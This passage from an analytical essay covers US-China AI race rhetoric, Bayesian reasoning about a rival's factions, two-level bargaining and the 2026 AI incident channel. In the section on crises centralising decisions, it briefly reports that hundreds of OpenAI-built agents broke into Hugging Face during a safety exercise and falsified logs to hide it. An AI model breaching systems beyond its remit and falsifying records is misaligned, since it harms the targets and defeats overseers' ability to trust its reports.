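Snyder's theory fits American AI policy only partly. Technology companies and defence contractors can all gain from light regulation and military spending, so they have something to trade. But Anthropic wants tight chip controls and Nvidia wants to sell chips, and no bargain can give both what they want. American chip policy has gone back and forth between these positions, which looks more like a contest between coalitions than the accumulation of programmes he described.

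### How the race argument reached Washington

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its AI plan. That year, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

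In 2021 a commission on AI and national security, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt and including many people from the industry, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Companies that sold AI to the military made the same case. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period Scale AI won a $249 million contract. Its head told a House panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

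The case for chip controls also had backers who did not sell chips or weapons, so a desire for contracts does not explain their support. Triolo traces the case to researchers who worried about anyone misusing AI and who saw chips as the part of the technology that a government could most easily restrict. He argues that their concern narrowed to China between 2021 and 2022. Several of the officials who designed the October 2022 controls came from research groups funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes.

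Companies also used the argument against regulation. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 suggestions to the government for the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them help from their own government and perhaps from other governments.

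Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Transformer it was "an open secret in DC" that people could get any proposal through by linking it to China. People on both sides of the chip dispute do this. Amodei argued for tighter controls because China might otherwise build powerful AI first. Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Because the same premise is used to support opposite policies, a politician who accepts that there is a race still has to decide what to do about it.

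Transformer discloses its own interests. Its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, and the article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others who doubt that there is a race. The article documents well what companies said and gained, but its evidence that their words made a difference is weaker, because Congress might have raised military AI spending anyway.

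### A commission that asked for a race

The clearest official call for a race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Its members are private citizens appointed by the leaders of both parties in Congress. Rendall and colleagues quote its proposal for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability.

The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies the highest priority rating. The companies would have run the race with public money, whereas the original Manhattan Project was a secret government enterprise. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, also advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI to the military, and later became an under secretary of state.

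Helberg's job does not show that he was insincere, and the commission had eleven other members. A more serious weakness is the lack of evidence, which Garrison Lovely pointed out. Congress has not created the programme. In November 2025 Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a new Energy Department project, to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to apply AI to scientific research.

### Whether the race began as a fiction

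In a May 2025 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, described as "the most dangerous fiction" the idea that the United States and China were both racing towards AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that this was largely true of the United States but not of China. He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that American companies were racing each other to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification.

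He did not claim that AGI would be harmless or unimportant. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage from the paper that calls it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading country keep its lead indefinitely. He thought the fiction was dangerous because the Chinese government might come to believe it and start racing.

Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant there pointed to its opening line about global dominance and said it made things very hard for people in China who argued for safety rules. This is a single remark, and the speaker may have wanted Americans to hear it, but it fits Charles Glaser's point that one state's actions can change who wins arguments inside its rival.

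The word "fiction" was already too strong for the evidence in 2025, because outsiders could not see what Chinese leaders were planning. It is harder to defend now that several Chinese companies have said they want AGI and officials have reportedly pressed them to match Mythos. Ó hÉigeartaigh could answer that his prediction is coming true. Someone who believed in the race all along could cite the same events, and no public evidence so far settles which of them is right.

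### What defenders of the race argument can answer

Defenders can point out that the competition is real, and the critics mostly agree. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that AI rivalry between the two countries was inevitable for now. Graylin, who thinks Washington has misdiagnosed the race, estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by two to three months, down from more than a year. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a self-reinforcing contest in which American controls lead Beijing to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Mark Kennedy, who directs a research institute on strategic competition, put most of the blame on China. Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, cites laws that make Chinese companies share data with the state and China's mixing of civilian and military technology, and says the United States was right to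 restrict chips.

These points support controls on military technology and a good deal of caution, but they do not show that China is racing to AGI or that anyone in Beijing is directing the whole effort. Graylin notes that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025.

Many people who invoke the race are also sincere. Transformer acknowledges that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It cites Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. People speaking on background have less reason to perform for voters, though they still want to persuade the reporter. A change of position can be sincere too. Triolo recalls that in 2017 Amodei warned that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 he wanted the United States to win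 it. His company gained from the new position, since controls hold back its Chinese competitors, but DeepSeek's progress would also have given a disinterested person reason to reconsider.

Finally, a claim can serve the person who makes it and still be true. In the 1930s Winston Churchill was out of office, and warning about German rearmament was his best way back. He exaggerated the size of the German air force, but he was right about the danger, and dismissing him because he stood to gain would have been a serious mistake.

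When a speaker has a stake in a claim, their making it is only weak evidence that it is true. Suppose a company that wants lighter regulation has a 90 per cent chance of saying "China is racing to AGI" if that is true, and an 80 per cent chance if it is false. A senator who thought the claim 50 per cent likely should raise that to about 53 per cent after hearing the company make it. The senator should also discount Nvidia's claim that export controls don't work, and the claims of researchers whose hopes for cooperation depend on China's not racing. The senator would learn more by asking what evidence a claim is based on, as the intelligence official who heard Altman's pitch in 2017 apparently did.

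## Assessing a rival whose factions disagree

When a senator asks what evidence supports a claim about China's role in an arms race, an analyst needs to start with what people in China did and work out what, if anything, their government wants. The analyst can do this in four steps.

1. Name the body that acted. "A company announced" or "the planning commission ordered" is a better start than "China decided".
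2. Find out what that body controls, such as chips, money, laws or troops.
3. Write down several explanations for the act, at least one with a single plan behind it and at least one without.
4. Look for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

Writing down the alternatives early gives some protection against the bias Heuer described, because an analyst who starts with one plan in mind can make almost any evidence fit it.

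### An announcement and a transfer of chips

Suppose a large firm in the invented country announces that it is trying to build AGI. A foreign analyst considers three explanations. Before the announcement, she gave a 30 per cent probability that the country's leaders were directing a race, 50 per cent that firms were racing one another while the leaders tolerated it, and 20 per cent that the security organ was backing the firm without the leaders' approval.

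She then asks how likely the announcement would be under each. Firms like to promise AGI whoever stands behind them, so she settles on 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each starting probability by the matching likelihood and divide by the sum of the three products. For the directed race this gives

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.81 = 33%.

Her estimate has barely moved. Suppose she learns instead that the state has taken scarce chips from several competing firms and given them to one laboratory. Leaders who wanted AGI soon might well do this, though they might also keep several laboratories going as insurance, so she puts the likelihood at 0.6. Firms racing one another don't hand over their chips, and the security organ has no authority over the firms, so she puts the other two likelihoods at only 0.1 each.

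| Explanation | At the start | After the announcement | After the transfer | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders direct a race | 30% | 33% | 72% | 75% |
| Firms race, leaders tolerate it | 50% | 49% | 20% | 19% |
| Security organ acts alone | 20% | 17% | 8% | 6% |

Once she knows about the transfer, the announcement adds only three points. Even three points is too many if the firm made the announcement because it knew the chips were coming, since she would then be counting the same evidence twice.

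The result depends on the second step, finding out what each body controls. If the security organ could in fact reassign chips, she might raise its likelihood from 0.1 to 0.5. After the transfer, she would then put the directed race at 55 per cent and the security organ at 30.

Looking for a transfer and finding none is also evidence. The probability of a directed race falls from 30 per cent to 16 per cent if she would certainly have noticed a transfer, and to 24 per cent if she notices only half of them.

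All these numbers are guesses, and a colleague who started with 10 per cent for the directed race would reach only 40 after the transfer. But both analysts would have changed their estimates a lot, and they could see that their remaining disagreement came from their different starting estimates. Whether 72 per cent would justify a build-up depends on payoffs like those behind the one-third threshold for restraint.

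### When to treat the rival as one

A defence planner may reply that capabilities matter whoever holds them, which is right when the holder could use the capability at once and the defence threatens nobody. If an AI system can find the security flaws in a hospital's network, for example, the hospital needs protection whether an army or a start-up owns the system. The reply is less convincing when the capability would first have to change hands. Seven rival firms with 100,000 chips each can't train the model that one firm with 700,000 could, unless somebody makes them pool their chips.

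A planner who adds up everything in a country can also cause harm. In Kreps and colleagues' collection on the AGI race, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A government that thought its rival was close to being able to disarm it with AGI might attack first, even if such a strike is impossible. Mueller also points out that a victim may be unable to tell who carried out a cyberattack or an act of sabotage, which weakens the threat of retaliation. So a government that wants to punish an attack, not just survive it, needs to know who was behind it.

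Another argument for assuming unity, that crises centralise decisions as the missile crisis did in Kennedy's White House, holds only when leaders know what has happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been Chinese, no one in Washington could have given Beijing a truthful explanation for a week.

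A crisis centralises only the decisions that people make during it. By then, ministries and firms have spent several years choosing what to build, and a leader has to work with the result.

### Whether governments will take over their laboratories

Today's rival firms may later become a single programme. In *AI Researchers Don’t Understand the State*, an internet forum post, testdrivenzen argues that people who work on AI wrongly treat governments as the background to a competition between companies. The company that builds superintelligence first would have to stop everybody else from building it irresponsibly. That would require control over every government on Earth, and testdrivenzen asks why governments would allow it.

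The argument shows that governments would have a strong motive to step in before the end, but not that they would notice in time or be able to run what they seized.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how governments might take over AI development. China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and concentrates chips at one site. In one of the two endings, the American president uses the 1950 Defense Production Act to move most of the trailing companies' computing power to the leading one. The analyst in the invented example was looking for this kind of transfer. Several Chinese developers were still competing for chips in late 2026, so as far as outsiders can tell, the Chinese part has not happened on schedule. However, *AI 2027* presents its scenario as one plausible course of events, so a missed date does not refute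 the general idea.

An American president who wanted to take over the laboratories would probably need Congress to pass a law, or a generous reading of an existing one. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a law that Congress had passed the year before. Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, without such a law, and the Supreme Court made him give them back.

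Events in 2026 suggest that the US government prefers partial control of AI companies. When the Pentagon could not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic, it excluded the company instead of commandeering it. The June order on model testing and the White House accord also left the companies privately owned and competing with one another.

The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles. In November 2020 regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. But stopping a company takes much less skill than running its research. If officials moved chips and assigned engineers to a single site, the best engineers might work less well there or go abroad.

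A planner who treats a rival as one programme because she expects its government to take over is predicting both that the takeover will happen and that it will happen before AGI arrives. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the government will eventually take over, and a 50 per cent chance that, if it does, it will do so before AGI, she should put the chance of a takeover in time at 30 per cent. Even then, the rival's divisions might persist, as they did in the German uranium project.

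### Signals, promises and concessions

A government can often ignore its rival's factions if it only wants to defend itself, but to negotiate, it needs to know whose statements to believe and who can keep their promises.

Mixed signals are the most visible problem, but they can come from a single leader as well as from competing factions. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, that both leaders wanted regulations on AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant that each country should regulate for itself, or he may not have settled on a view.

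The American chip rule of 16 November shows why an analyst should check which part of a government was behind a decision. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also leads the American side in the AI talks with China. A few days earlier, he had publicly criticized Commerce for not adding a company linked to suspected chip smuggling to a trade blacklist. When CNBC asked him about disagreements in the cabinet, he said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

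In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero sees such divisions as an opening for Beijing and advises Chinese officials to "negotiate night and day" with the "friendly pockets" of Trump's team. Bessent would be an obvious candidate because he manages relations with China and speaks of a constructive relationship, but his department wrote the rule that Beijing wants to soften. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he also warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. He may want both stable trade and tight limits on chips. A Chinese negotiator who had considered him a moderate would have been surprised by the events of 16 November.

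Garcia Herrero also advises Beijing not to restore its export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. This restraint might help Americans who argue that cooperation pays off, but it might equally help those who want more chip controls, because they could say that the last ones did the United States no harm. Glaser argued that the effect depends on what the factions disagree about. The supposed moderates may also not exist, as Reagan's officials found in Tehran.

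### Agreements that have to win twice

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of such bargaining in a 1988 article, "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics". He described international negotiation as a *two-level game*. At the first level, negotiators for two governments look for a deal. At the second, each has to get the deal accepted at home. Putnam called the set of deals that a side could get accepted at home its *win-set*. Agreement is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

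Suppose two countries are negotiating how many days each may wait before telling the other about an AI incident. The first country's agencies and companies will accept no fewer than two days, because they want time to protect their secrets. The second country's officials will accept up to five, so any figure from two to five could work. If the first country's agencies insist on at least four, only four or five remains, and its negotiator gets a longer wait because he has less freedom at home. If they insist on at least seven, no deal is possible, even if both leaders want one.

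Negotiators have a reason to exaggerate divisions at home. A foreign minister who says "my generals will never accept this" may be reporting a real disagreement or inventing one to get better terms.

Putnam distinguished deliberate cheating from involuntary defection, his term for when a leader signs an agreement in good faith but fails to get it accepted. Wilson, for example, signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the Senate rejected it. A rival who treats every broken promise as cheating will misjudge such a leader.

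Putnam counted as acceptance at home any decision that a deal needs to take effect, even if there is no vote. This includes the cooperation of officials who could quietly refuse to carry out the deal. The theory therefore also applies to China, though outsiders can see much less of the domestic bargaining there.

Division can also make agreements easier. Putnam's main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were asking for. Foreign pressure helped these minorities win arguments they had been losing, and it could not have worked this way on a perfectly united government.

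### The AI dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Chinese state media and commentators then said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings gave nearly the opposite explanation in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He said Trump felt free to talk because he was confident that the United States was ahead. Trump's agreement to talk is consistent with both explanations, so by itself it doesn't show which is right.

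After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House may have overstated what Xi had accepted, or the ministry may have preferred its own vocabulary.

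The difference in names probably matters little, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Someone who took the American name literally might think the channel covered only machines far beyond human ability, and therefore not the OpenAI agents.

The choice of officials may tell us more. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in earlier AI talks and treated AI as a security issue. Chinese officials seemed to see the talks more as a pillar of stable relations, as climate talks had once been. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who both deal mainly with the economy, now lead the talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before the September summit.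 Economic officials can exchange a promise on AI for one on tariffs, but they don't command soldiers or run laboratories.

This limits what the incident channel can do. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. A California law already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but to a state agency. Trump has told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If a challenge to California's law succeeded before Congress passed a replacement, one part of the administration would have cut off information that another part had promised to share.

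In China, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the internet regulator within hours. It is less clear whether this rule covers an AI agent that breaks into somebody else's network, or how quickly the regulator would tell He.

Two meetings in November produced few details. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss a separate system for military crises, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the AI dialogue would cover ways to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on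 AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. It also reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the chip rule the Commerce Department had issued three days before. The first reports of the summit mentioned more cooperation on AI, but no definition of an incident and no specific office that would answer a call.

Bessent then went further, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing.

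The Pentagon, not the treasury secretary, would have to carry out this promise, and earlier in the year it refused to accept a ban on fully autonomous weapons in its contract with Anthropic. The promise and the refusal are compatible, since the word "major" leaves room for small autonomous operations and the Pentagon may have objected only to a company setting the rules. Xi chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces, so he is better placed than the treasury secretary to hold them to a promise. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and every human check takes time.

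Congress could upset the arrangement without voting on it. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that Democrats were preparing to press for strict chip controls when the new Congress meets in January 2027, after their gains in the November elections. One precedent for what might follow is the visit to Taiwan in August 2022 by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House. She went although Biden had said that the military thought the trip a bad idea, and Beijing suspended military communications with the United States in response. Chinese officials may have believed that Biden could have stopped her, or they may have understood the American separation of powers and wanted the visit to have consequences.

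The two governments agreed to restore those contacts in November 2023, but UA.News reports that they made limited use of them. A hotline also helps only if both sides answer it. After an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and the Chinese side declined.

### Whether outsiders know enough

One objection is that outsiders rarely know enough about a rival's factions to act on them, and the record supports it. Truman was wrong about Stalin's colleagues, and experts still can't say whether any ministry objected to holding up Nvidia's chips in Hong Kong. Even in Washington, where officials talk to reporters every day, it is hard to tell which faction Bessent belongs to. A policy based on a mistaken view of a rival's factions may do more damage than one that ignores them.

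The difficulty of judging a rival's factions from outside is a good argument against policies that try to favour one of them. Suppose a concession to supposed moderates gains 10 if the guess about them is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, while a plain exchange that both sides can check gains 4 either way. If c is the chance that the guess is right, the concession is worth 20c − 10 on average. It beats the exchange only if c is above 70 per cent, and outsiders will seldom be that sure.

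But not knowing a rival's factions does not justify assuming that it has none. A negotiator who treats "Beijing" as one person is also guessing, because she assumes that whoever signs can make the other officials comply. She can often check this assumption without knowing anyone's private views. For the incident channel, she would need to know which office receives a company's report, how long it may keep the report, and whether it can wake a leader at night. The two governments could find out by staging a harmless incident and timing the reply.
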